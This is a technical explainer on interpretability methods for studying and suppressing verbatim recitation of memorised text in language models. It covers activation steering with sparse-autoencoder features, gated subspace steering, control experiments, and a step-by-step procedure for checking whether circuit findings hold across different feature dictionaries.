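Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, steered Gemma 2 9B IT, a nine-billion-parameter chat model, using SAEs with 131,072 features per layer. They asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known books, including *Pride and Prejudice* and the first Harry Potter novel. Each of their 100 runs drew a layer (9, 20 or 31), a feature from that layer and a strength β between −100 and 100, all at random. Steering changed the activation a to

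a′ = a + αβv

where v is the feature's decoder vector and α is the highest activation observed for the feature.

The recitation score is the length of the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both the answer and the true opening, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the opening. This is looser than the 32-token test, because a paraphrase that keeps some of the words still scores above zero. The prompt also differs, giving the model a title instead of the beginning of the passage.

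The score fell as β moved away from zero in either direction, and dropped significantly beyond 50 in all three layers. The paper plots this drop but gives no average. Suri and colleagues could not find a specific feature that caused the drop, and concluded that any perturbation of this kind reduces memorisation.

The 100 runs covered at most 100 of 393,216 features, so a feature specific to one of the books would almost certainly not have been among them. The experiment shows that stopping a recitation doesn't require such a feature, but it can't establish whether any exist.

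The printed examples, all from the Harry Potter prompt, involve general features. Strengthening a feature for Shakespeare quotations made the model write imitation Elizabethan verse. A San Francisco feature led to "It was a chilly morning in San Francisco", and a cat feature led to remarks about the word "meow". With a rhyme feature at −64, the model stopped reciting the original sentence but still began with its name and address, Mr. Dursley of number four, Privet Drive, before making up a different story.

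### Why later layers did better

Suri and colleagues also had the steered model paraphrase 50 news sentences. In the table, METEOR and BERTScore measure how close its paraphrases are to human ones. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, GPT-2, predicts the text, relative to text from the unsteered model, so higher is worse.

| Steered layer | METEOR | BERTScore | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
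| none | 33.6 | 59.4 | 1.00 |
| 31 | 21.9 | 50.3 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 46.0 | 1.80 |
| 9 | 13.9 | 42.2 | 2.17 |

Steering layer 31 did the least damage, but it still lowered the METEOR score by a third, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "minimal degradation". The perplexity figures are averages over all steering strengths, so the damage at strengths high enough to stop a recitation is probably greater.

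Suri and colleagues think the difference arises because early layers handle grammar and basic structure, which steering easily disrupts, while later layers handle more abstract meaning. A simpler explanation is that a change in layer 9 passes through about 30 more layers, and a change in layer 31 through about ten. The same β may also be larger relative to the activations in one layer than in another.

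Steering layer 31 left performance close to normal on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge. But those tests need only a short answer, such as "True" or the letter of an option, and a short answer is harder to disrupt than a recitation. The result therefore may not mean that steering there affects memory more than reasoning.

### Stopping recitation without a dictionary

Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, derive the direction to change by comparing the model with a reference model that has seen less of the memorised text, such as an earlier checkpoint. For each token they calculate

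ω = log p(token, model) − log p(token, reference)

Suppose the training data contains "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". Both models expect "is", so ω is near zero there, but only the model that has learned the number gives its digits a high probability. From the positions with positive ω, Zhang and colleagues compute a probe direction u, which responds to such positions, and a steering direction v, which lowers the probability of the memorised tokens. While the model writes, their method calculates s = u · h from the activation h in one layer. If the size of s exceeds a threshold, the activation becomes

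h′ = h − βsv

and otherwise it stays the same. The method, Gated Subspace Steering (GSS), has the same parts as a single transcoder feature, with a direction to read, a threshold and a direction to write. It requires no dictionary.

Zhang and colleagues compared it with other methods on TinyMem, a set of small models for testing ways to reduce memorisation. The table gives their results for a language model that had memorised either noisy passages or "backdoor" passages, which follow a trigger in the prompt. LEACE removes whatever a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. AlphaSteer is a steering method designed to make models refuse requests. LUNAR redirects activations by retraining a weight matrix.

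| Method | Noisy passages recited | Perplexity | Backdoor passages recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17.6% | 57.7 | 100% | 58.5 |
| LEACE | 13.2% | 65.6 | 100% | 65.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 0% | 64.3 | 0% | 76.1 |
| LUNAR | 0% | 67.4 | 0% | 76.0 |
| GSS | 0% | 63.1 | 0% | 63.2 |

The paper doesn't describe any of these methods as using an SAE, so we can't tell from the comparison whether dictionary features would do better or worse. It does show that recitation can be stopped without a dictionary, with a moderate loss in performance. The loss was greater in ordinary pretrained models. In Pythia 6.9B, GSS reduced the share of passages recited from 89.3% to 7.0% and raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2.

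The directions that GSS finds are not specific to memorised text. In Pythia 2.8B, with one of the stronger settings, the probe exceeded its threshold at least once in 96.9% of memorised passages, but also in 78.4% of ordinary ones. In a Qwen model that had memorised solutions to maths problems, the probe exceeded its threshold at least once in every text, memorised or not. Steering that model reduced recitation from 99.7% to 53.8%, but its accuracy on new problems that it had previously solved also fell, from 98.2% to 77.7%.

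Some recitations also turned into near-copies. With weak steering in Pythia 2.8B, exact reproductions fell from 53.5% to 24.8%, while outputs that were close in meaning but not exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the information is still in the model and the recitations return once the steering stops.

### Random directions are too easy a control

A large change to a model's activations can disrupt any output, so a researcher who steers one feature also needs to know what an equally large change in another direction would do. Researchers often use a random direction as the control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show why this control is not enough, although they used ordinary prompts, not memorised text.

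In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was steered with a feature labelled as concerning AI capabilities while it explained how to make tomato soup, how an engine works and how to change a tyre. Although the feature is unrelated to these tasks, strong negative steering reduced the variety of words to 27% of normal, and 12.5% of the outputs broke down. Steering with random directions of the same length left variety at 90%, and no outputs broke down. If features generally disrupt text more than random directions do, a feature unrelated to a passage could still stop the model from reciting it when a random direction doesn't.

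Other features from the same dictionary make a stricter control. In Qwen3 1.7B, suppressing three features together sometimes produced recipes and instructions with meaningless codes in place of the content. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then suppressed five other sets of three features that were active on such prompts, using a push of the same size. All five sets broke more outputs than the original three (8.3 to 54.2%, compared with 4.2%). But none of their 360 outputs contained the meaningless codes, compared with seven of 72 for the original set, so counting broken outputs alone would have missed what distinguished the original features.

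For a recited licence, the equivalent control would be to steer other features that are active on the licence. If most of them also stop the recitation, the result is weak evidence about the chosen feature. Judging by the 100 random features in Gemma, this could easily happen at high strengths.

In a related control for GSS, Zhang and colleagues computed the directions from randomly chosen positions instead of those with high ω. In a TinyMem maths model with backdoor passages, this still reduced recitation from 99.4% to 21.4%, while directions from high-ω positions reduced it to zero. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on locating the memorised tokens. With noisy passages in the language model, however, directions from random positions didn't reduce recitation.

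Steering strengths may not be comparable across feature dictionaries. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that doubling the length of a decoder vector and halving the feature's activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. A strength of 50 can therefore change the model's activations twice as much with one dictionary as with another, so researchers should compare the size of that change.

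Researchers should also check that the steered text is still normal prose. In one of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, a standard detector for loops and very short outputs found no problems even though the variety of words had fallen to 35% of normal. Perplexity can also mislead because repeated phrases are easy to predict, so the perplexity figures for Gemma may understate the damage.

### A route the model does not normally use

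A direction can pass these controls and still mislead, because steering can stop a recitation through a mechanism that the model doesn't use when it recites. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, in which researchers change the activation along a direction with two parts. One part varies with the concept being studied but has no effect on the output. The other strongly affects the output but is normally dormant. The intervention passes a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer.

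The numbers in this example are invented. At the token before " sell" in the MIT licence, the activation has a component x, which is 1 in the licence and 0 in other text, and a component y, which is 0 in both. Nothing in the model uses x. Each unit of y would add 6 points to the score of " sell". That score is currently 9, all from elsewhere in the model, and the next-highest token scores 7.

A researcher tests the direction (x + y)/√2 by replacing its value in the licence with its value in other text:

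| | x | y | Score of " sell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| licence, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| other text | 0 | 0 | – |
| licence, after the change | 0.5 | −0.5 | 6 |

The score falls below 7 and the recitation stops. The direction also looks specific to the licence, since its value is higher there than in other text. But neither x nor y contributed to " sell" before the change. Setting x alone to 0 would have had no effect, so a researcher who knew how to separate the two parts would find the problem by testing each one.

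Dictionary training partly protects against this. A feature that wrote along y would add to the reconstruction error whenever it fired, so its decoder vector should have only a small component along y. Strong steering can make even a small component matter. If the component is 0.05, removing a feature with an activation of 4 changes y by 0.2, or 1.2 points in this example. Steering the same feature by 80 changes y by 4, or 24 points. Removing a feature's natural activation is therefore better evidence about the mechanism than pushing the feature far outside its usual range.

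GSS chooses v by how strongly a change along it would affect the output, without requiring the model's own activations to vary in that direction. Zhang and colleagues keep u and v separate because recognising a memorised position and changing the prediction are different tasks. This makes sense for suppressing recitation, but it means that successful suppression is not evidence that the model normally recites by writing along v.

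### When removing a feature changes nothing

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a feature because the recitation continues without it. If either of two routes is enough to produce " sell", removing one leaves the recitation intact. As with the three invented dictionaries of different sizes, the result depends on whether the dictionary represents the routes with separate features or a single one. Separate features would each look unnecessary, while a combined feature would seem to control the recitation.

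Removing several features together can reveal such redundancy. In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's test on Qwen, suppressing all three features filled some of the recipes and instructions with codes, while suppressing any one of them at the same strength left the text intact. But suppressing all three also makes a larger push, here about 1.9 times as large as suppressing one. When a single feature received a push of similar size, one of 90 outputs contained the codes, compared with seven of 72 for all three. This suggests that the combination matters, though the confidence intervals just touch. In Llama, a single feature pushed about as far caused nearly as much damage as three, so the apparent redundancy there could be due to the size of the push.

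### What the model writes instead

Researchers usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, but the label may not describe what steering the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend a "steering grid", which tests a feature at several positive and negative strengths, alone and with other features, and compares the effects with those of random directions of the same size.

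In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was labelled as the model saying that it is only an AI. Reducing it lowered the share of answers with such a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label. But the model also wrote as "we" in every answer, up from 6%, and the text was as varied as normal. In Qwen, 87.5% of answers had a disclaimer without steering. Steering a similar feature lowered this to 3% with a strong negative push and to zero with a strong positive one. A researcher who tried only one of these pushes would be misled about what the feature does. It is unclear how common such cases are, since a screen of 50 features in Qwen found no other convincing ones.

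A feature that fires only on the MIT licence could behave in the same way. If changing it made the model write a recipe or switch to verse, the recitation would stop only because the subject or style had changed. If the feature carries the exact wording of the licence, removing it should leave fluent legal text with different words. A specific change that the researcher predicted, like the switch from " sell" to " selling" when steering the verb features, is therefore more informative than a recitation that breaks off.

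### Control is easier to establish than mechanism

The mechanism may not matter to someone who wants to keep a model from reciting. They need to know how much recitation the intervention prevents and how much it harms performance on other tasks, and both can change sharply with the number of copies of a text in the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen on fictional customer records mixed with maths problems. With three copies of each record, strong steering reduced the share of records they could fully extract from 77% to 1%, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, they could still fully extract 84% of the records, and every email address.

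Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a well-controlled intervention supports a causal claim about the change the researcher made, but that explaining what the unmodified model does requires further evidence. To explain how the model recites the licence, the researcher would have to show that removing the feature's natural activation alters the tokens that the graph predicts, that comparable features don't have the same effect, and that the signal travels through the later features shown in the graph. Nobody has yet done this for a recited passage with features from two different dictionaries.

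## How to test whether a conclusion survives a change of dictionary

A researcher who has traced a recitation with one dictionary can repeat the analysis with others to find out how much of the explanation comes from the model rather than the dictionary. The procedure below has seven steps. Researchers have used most of them separately, usually on text the model had not memorised, but nobody seems to have applied all seven to one recited passage.

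### Step 1: State the claim so that it can fail

The claim "Gemma recites the licence with general circuits" is hard to test, because almost any graph contains something general. A better version is "over half of the contribution to the recited token passes through features that also fire on unrelated text". This version includes a measurable quantity and a threshold, so it can be shown false using a graph.

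The researcher still has to define "passes through" and say when a feature counts as general, for example if it fires on at least 2% of 1,000 newly written texts with similar grammar. If we count direct contributions in the first invented graph for "Four score and seven years", the say-years and number features supply 6.5 of the 9.0 points (72%), so the claim seems to hold. But half of the say-years feature's input comes from the address feature, which is specific to the speech. If we trace every contribution back and count only paths that avoid the address feature and the error nodes, 2.9 points (32%) are left, and the claim fails. Tracing back suits the question better because a general feature that depends on a passage-specific one is poor evidence of a general mechanism.

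In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify the exact quantity that would answer their question, the changes they can make to the model, and the explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. In one of their examples, researchers change the activations in one layer and the model then refuses a request. This doesn't show that the layer contains the model's refusal mechanism.

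Lin and Liu (2026), in a different paper also called *Position*, want researchers who make causal claims to disclose their assumptions. They say a paper should state in its abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the dictionary recovers the model's own features and that it captures everything relevant to the behaviour. Changing the dictionary tests the first assumption, and measuring the error nodes tests the second.

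Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found no section on such assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. They also report finding no such section in a set of 30 papers. But the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed a section in the main text.

If the researcher can't describe a result that would contradict the claim, the remaining steps can't test it.

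### Step 2: Change one choice at a time

The researcher starts from one dictionary and changes its architecture, size, L0, seed or training text while keeping everything else fixed. With three seeds and two options for each of the other four choices, testing every combination takes 48 dictionaries. Changing one of those four choices at a time, with three seeds for each setting, takes only 15 but misses effects that depend on a combination of changes. A passage-specific feature might appear only in a dictionary that is both large and very sparse.

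When several settings change together, the cause of a difference in results is unclear. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of steering a model to answer in a chosen language. Directions computed from the model's activations scored 84.5, and directions computed from SAE features scored 42.3. But the two results came from different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap.

The dictionaries being compared should reconstruct the model about equally well, including on the recited passage. Two dictionaries with the same average error on web text could differ widely on a recited licence. It is useful to measure the share of the contribution that comes from error nodes, because it limits what a graph can show. Suppose general paths carry 35% of the contribution, passage-specific paths 25% and error nodes 40%. The true general share could be anywhere from 35%, if the errors contain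 no general steps, to 75%, if they contain only general steps, so this dictionary can't be used to determine whether it exceeds half.

A PLT and a CLT may not match in both reconstruction error and L0. The researcher can train each at several values of L0, compare the versions with similar errors on the passage, and report the L0 of each. In an experiment on artificial data that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, raising L0 from 20 to 50 active features per input reduced the share of true features that TopK SAEs recovered from 98.4% to 23.4%.

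The most useful changes to the training text are reducing the number of copies of the passage in stages and adding an invented passage that appears equally often.

If the result changes with one of these choices, the researcher has to include that choice in the claim. A claim such as "Over half of the contribution is general in PLTs of this size" is narrower but may still be correct.

### Step 3: Compare the quantity in the claim

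A similarity score such as PW-MCC shows whether the same features appear in different dictionaries, but the claim in step 1 could hold in every dictionary even if no individual feature reappeared. The researcher should therefore use each dictionary to calculate the general share, the contribution of each layer and the effect of ablation.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, use a measure of ablation that would also suit recitation. Their study concerns AI agents that write and read notes about a user, not text memorised in training. Using per-layer transcoders, they ablated the ten most important features of each circuit and compared the effect with that of random features active in the same layers and at the same token:

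causal gap = |mean Δp(circuit) − mean Δp(random)|

Δp is the change in the probability of the model's original prediction. For the circuit that writes notes, the gap was 0.697 in a Qwen model with four billion parameters and 0.224 in one with eight billion. Part of this difference came from ablating only ten features. When the researchers ablated 100, the gap rose to 0.358 in the larger model and stayed at about 0.7 in the smaller one.

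A larger dictionary could cause the same problem. If one feature splits into five, ablating the top ten features may remove much less of the circuit. The researcher should measure the effect for several numbers of features, or ablate enough features to cover the same share of the contribution in each dictionary.

The Jaccard overlap compares two circuits within one dictionary:

J(A, B) = (features in both) / (features in either)

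Mao and colleagues calculated the overlap between circuits using the 30 most important features of each. In the four-billion-parameter model, the circuits for writing and reading notes shared eight of their 52 distinct features, an overlap of 0.154. A researcher studying a recited licence would compare its circuit with the circuit for a new text that has similar grammar. A high overlap would support the claim that the model reuses general features. Feature splitting can lower the overlap, so the researcher also needs, as a reference, the overlap between the circuits for two new texts in the same dictionary.

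Mao and colleagues repeated their analysis on Gemma 3 and again found that the circuit for managing notes appears in smaller models than the circuits for writing and reading them. This makes the finding less likely to be specific to Qwen. But they changed the model and the dictionary together and used per-layer transcoders both times, so their test doesn't show whether the finding would hold with a different dictionary architecture.

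If the share attributed to general features differs between dictionaries but the ablation effect doesn't, the dictionaries probably divide the same information differently. In that case, the claim about general features fails, but a claim about the total ablation effect may still hold.

### Step 4: Confirm the result in the original model

Ablations should take place in the original model and leave the reconstruction error unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the formula

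h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where h is the original activation, D is the decoder matrix, and z and z′ are the feature activations before and after the edit. Suppose an MLP adds 10 points to the score of " sell", of which the features account for 8 and the error node for 2. Ablating a feature worth 3 points should leave 7. If the researcher instead replaced the MLP's output with the edited reconstruction, only 5 would be left. With the next-highest token at 6, the recitation would stop only because of the missing error.

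When a PLT graph shows an intermediate step that a CLT graph lacks, the best test is to ablate what one layer passes to the next. Lange and colleagues could do this easily in their toy model because every quantity had its own direction. In a language model, the researcher could remove the suspected intermediate feature from the later MLPs' inputs but leave it in the residual stream that reaches the output. The score of " sell" should fall if the later layers depend on this feature, and hardly change if they compute their results in parallel from earlier information.

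Making the same change on new text serves as a control, because the later layers might depend on the feature for almost any text. If the original model doesn't respond as a graph predicts, the graph is wrong about the mechanism, even if every dictionary gives a similar graph.

### Step 5: Change the text

The verb features that Lange and colleagues found in the MIT licence also fired on an invented licence, which is evidence that they are general. To test a feature that is supposedly specific to one passage, the researcher instead changes words in the prefix and records whether the model still recites the passage and whether the feature still fires.

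| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Model still recites | expected if the feature causes recall | model can recite without the feature |
| Model stops reciting | feature alone does not produce recall | expected if the feature causes recall |

A single edit is weak evidence, because the feature and the recitation could each respond to the changed word independently. Suppose the researcher makes 40 edits and the model still recites the passage after 20 of them. If the feature fires after 18 of those 20 edits and only 3 of the others, it matches the recitation in 35 of 40 cases. A similar feature that matched in only about 20 cases would be a poor candidate for a cause of the recall.

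Paraphrases help distinguish memory for wording from memory for content. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests memory for content with questions about facts the model has seen only in documents. A feature that fires on both a passage and its paraphrase might represent the facts they share, in which case it would be neither specific to the wording nor part of a general grammar circuit. The "unrelated text" in the claim should therefore exclude paraphrases of the passage.

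If the supposedly general features stop firing whenever the passage changes slightly, the claim that general circuits produce the recitation becomes much weaker.

### Step 6: Use passages with a known number of copies

Researchers rarely know how often a model has seen a real licence, especially if they count near-copies. They can avoid this problem by planting passages in the training data, as Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did in *Hubble* with open models of one billion and eight billion parameters. For each perturbed model, trained with the planted text, they trained a standard model in the same way without it.

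The planted texts include passages from popular and little-read books and from Wikipedia articles about recent events. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They removed 7,540 documents that matched any of the planted texts so that the copy counts would be accurate. All the copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens.

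Researchers could use the twin models to test whether passage-specific features come from the model's memorisation or from repetition in the dictionary's training text. They would train one dictionary on each twin, using the same text with the same repeated passages. Passage-specific features that appeared only in the perturbed model's dictionary would more likely reflect memorisation by the model.

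In the perturbed model, the passage-specific share should also rise with the number of copies of the passage in its training data. If the share is the same for passages with 0 and 256 copies, it doesn't measure memorisation.

Other Hubble models vary how strongly the planted text is memorised while keeping the number of copies the same. Models memorised the text better when the training set had 100 billion tokens than when it had 500 billion. Another six models received the text at different stages of training, and models tended to forget text that did not appear again later. If the graphs looked as much like lookup for weakly memorised passages as for strongly memorised ones, the researcher would have reason to suspect the dictionary.

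A researcher who uses Hubble will probably have to train the dictionaries from scratch. *FictionalQA* requires less work because it uses existing models, including Gemma 2, for which PLTs and a CLT are available. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write documents about invented events in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and continued training the models on batches in which these documents made up 5% of the samples. Before this training, the models could reproduce almost none of the documents' last 50 tokens. They also couldn't reproduce held-out documents, however long the training continued.

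The held-out documents serve as controls. Some describe the same events as the training documents, but in a style the model hasn't seen used for those events. Others describe new events in familiar styles. A feature for an event's content should fire on the first kind but not the second, and a feature for exact wording should fire on neither.

Further training changes the model's activations, so the existing dictionaries may reconstruct them less well. Wei and colleagues also point out that models memorise differently in further training than in pretraining. Planted passages are also simpler than a real licence, which appears on the web in many slightly different versions. A dictionary that leads to the right conclusion about planted text could therefore still lead to the wrong one about the licence.

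### Step 7: Run null cases

A null case shows what the analysis finds when the proposed explanation can't be true. For ablation, the null case is ablating many random sets of features active at the same token and in the same layers.

The null case for passage-specific features is a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues found readable features in random models and compared several ways of randomising a model. In one version they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and in another they kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest. In a separate control they gave each token a new noise vector every time the token appeared, and the feature descriptions scored close to chance. Random models therefore seem to have readable features because each token has a consistent vector.

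For a recited licence, the most useful null case is probably the model with trained token vectors and otherwise random weights. It keeps the information in the text but removes what the later layers learned. The researcher would train a dictionary on this model and compare the number of licence-specific features in it with the number in the real model's dictionary. This null case can't test the effect of ablation, because a random model doesn't recite anything.

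To measure how closely a feature is tied to single tokens, which separated trained models from random ones better than readability did, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t. The entropy is 0 if the feature fires on only one kind of token and 3 if it fires equally on eight.

Entropy would not identify a memorised passage, however. A feature that fires on " or" only in the MIT licence has an entropy of 0, and so does a feature that fires on every " or" on the web. To tell them apart, the researcher has to measure how often each one fires on " or" in other texts.

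### Twelve invented runs

Suppose a researcher tests the claim that over half of the contribution to " sell" is general. They train twelve dictionaries, using PLTs and CLTs in two sizes with three seeds each. All reconstruct the passage about equally well, and error nodes account for little of the contribution. The table shows the general share in percent for each seed under two possible outcomes.

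| Architecture and features per layer | Result splits by architecture | Result scatters by seed |
|---|---|---|
| PLT, 16,000 | 66, 70, 68 | 33, 72, 51 |
| PLT, 64,000 | 60, 64, 62 | 64, 29, 57 |
| CLT, 16,000 | 25, 29, 27 | 70, 38, 45 |
| CLT, 64,000 | 19, 23, 21 | 31, 66, 50 |

The result depends mostly on architecture. The PLTs average 65% and the CLTs 24%, while the larger dictionaries are only 6 points lower than the smaller ones and seeds within a row differ by at most 4 points. The claim holds for every PLT and fails for every CLT, so at least one architecture must misrepresent the model. Training more seeds or averaging the two architectures would not resolve this.

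The researcher should then ablate the hand-off, as in step 4. Suppose " sell" normally scores 6 points more than the next-best token. The PLT graph predicts this lead will fall to 1.5, while the CLT graph predicts it will stay close to 6. If the lead falls to 2, the CLT has probably left out a real step. If it stays at 5.5, the model barely uses the step that the PLT graph shows. A lead of 4 suggests that the model uses both an intermediate step and a more direct route.

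When the result varies by seed, the two architectures have nearly the same average (51% and 50%), and so do the two sizes, but seeds within a row differ by 32 to 39 points. The claim holds in six of the twelve dictionaries, so a researcher with only one would have been as likely to confirm it as to reject it. The overall average of about 50% doesn't mean that the model uses lookup and grammar equally.

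If ablating all the features in each graph has nearly the same effect for every seed, the dictionaries may be dividing one stable subspace in different ways. The researcher could still make a claim about the subspace, or check whether neurons give a more stable division. If the ablation effects also vary widely between seeds, the dictionaries don't support any version of the claim.

### Supervised dictionaries as a benchmark

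All twelve dictionaries could miss the same part of the model's computation. For some tasks, researchers can check this with a dictionary computed from concepts they already know to be important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this for GPT-2 small in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used the same task as O'Neill and Bui, in which the model has to output the name that the sentence mentions only once.

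Earlier work had shown that the model uses three pieces of information, which are the name to output, the repeated name and the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues calculated a direction for every possible value of each. For example:

u(answer is Mary) = mean activation when the answer is Mary − mean activation over all prompts

They then reconstructed each activation as the overall mean plus the three directions that apply to the prompt. This supervised dictionary has no random seed or sparsity penalty.

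One study measured a dictionary's sufficiency by replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and checking how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. To measure necessity, it replaced the activations with their average plus the reconstruction error and checked how much of the preference disappeared. It also edited one piece of information in the activation, such as the name to output, and compared the model's answer with the answer it gave when it received the activation from a sentence with that change.

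SAEs trained only on sentences from this task did well on the sufficiency and necessity tests, but SAEs trained on general web text did not. Studies of recitation usually rely on dictionaries trained on general text, so they may have the same problem. In the editing test, TopK SAEs trained on the task were competitive with the supervised dictionary, while standard ReLU SAEs were much worse. An SAE whose decoder was left at its random starting values did worse still, so training the decoder had captured something useful for the task.

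A supervised dictionary would be harder to build for the MIT licence. The relevant information might include the form of the verb, the legal subject and whether the model has memorised the text. But the memorised licence has only one wording, so " sell" always appears in the same form and with the same subject. Averaging over copies of the licence therefore can't separate verb form and subject from memorisation.

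Planted passages would partly solve this problem. Wei and colleagues assigned the copies at random, so memorised and unseen passages should be similar on average. The difference between their mean activations would give a direction for whether the model has memorised a passage, but that direction would not contain the wording of any one passage. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the researcher's choice of concepts and that they tested it on highly regular sentences. When a model recites a passage, a supervised dictionary could show whether an SAE misses a known concept such as verb form, but not whether the list of concepts is complete.

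### What published dictionaries make possible

Training every dictionary from scratch takes a lot of compute, but researchers can make many of the necessary comparisons on Google's Gemma 3 using dictionaries that are already available. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes CLTs for only the two smallest, so the one-billion-parameter model is the largest on which researchers can compare all three kinds of dictionary.

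The SAEs and PLTs for every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features and target L0 values of 10 or 100. The CLTs have about 256,000 or 512,000 features and target L0 values of 50 or 150. For a CLT, L0 seems to count the active features in all layers together. If so, an L0 of 150 over 26 layers averages fewer than six active features per layer, compared with about ten for the sparsest PLTs. The researcher therefore has to compare reconstruction errors instead of relying on the stated settings.

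Each transcoder is also available with a skip connection, which is a learned linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The skip connection improves reconstruction, but whatever passes through it bypasses the features. It could therefore change the general share even if the model's mechanism stayed the same, so a researcher should not compare transcoders with and without one.

The collection is less useful for testing the effect of changing the seed, because it includes additional seeds for only one combination of size and L0 in each series. The PLTs with additional seeds cover just four layers of each model, which is not enough for a full attribution graph. All the dictionaries for the base models were trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, so the collection can't be used to test the effect of changing the training text.

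To fill these gaps, researchers have to train their own dictionaries. Training six CLTs, as in the invented example, would take about 816 GPU-hours if each were like the one Draye and colleagues trained for a one-billion-parameter model. According to McDougall and colleagues, a CLT's parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so most researchers probably can't run the full procedure on large models.

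Researchers can save compute by starting with the tests that require no training. Changing the text and ablating features in the original model both work with published dictionaries. The next step would be to retrain small PLTs with new seeds for the layers that matter most. If the features behind the claim do not reappear in those PLTs, there is little reason to train a set of CLTs.

### When dictionaries agree for the wrong reason

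Twelve dictionaries that agree are not twelve independent pieces of evidence, because they can share the same repeated training text, an objective that rewards sparsity, and graphs with frozen attention patterns. Changing the architecture, size and seed does not remove these sources of error.

Gemma Scope 2 has a more specific source of shared bias. To save time, McDougall and colleagues initialised their multi-layer dictionaries with features from the single-layer ones. They chose features starting from the earliest layer, and each time they chose one, they excluded the most similar features in later layers. In one multi-layer dictionary they examined, the features remained fairly similar to their starting values after training. If a PLT and a CLT from this collection agree, it may be partly because of this common origin. The method could also concentrate more CLT features in early layers,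 since it keeps the earliest version of a feature that appears in several layers.

Agreement between methods is more convincing when they are likely to fail in different ways. Neurons don't depend on a dictionary's training text, and Jacobian matching reduces the training pressure on a transcoder to learn datapoint features. Suppose a PLT graph of the licence shows a general step for lists of verbs. If the same step appears in the neurons of those layers, and removing it from the original model has the predicted effect, that is much stronger evidence for the step than finding it in another PLT trained on the same text.
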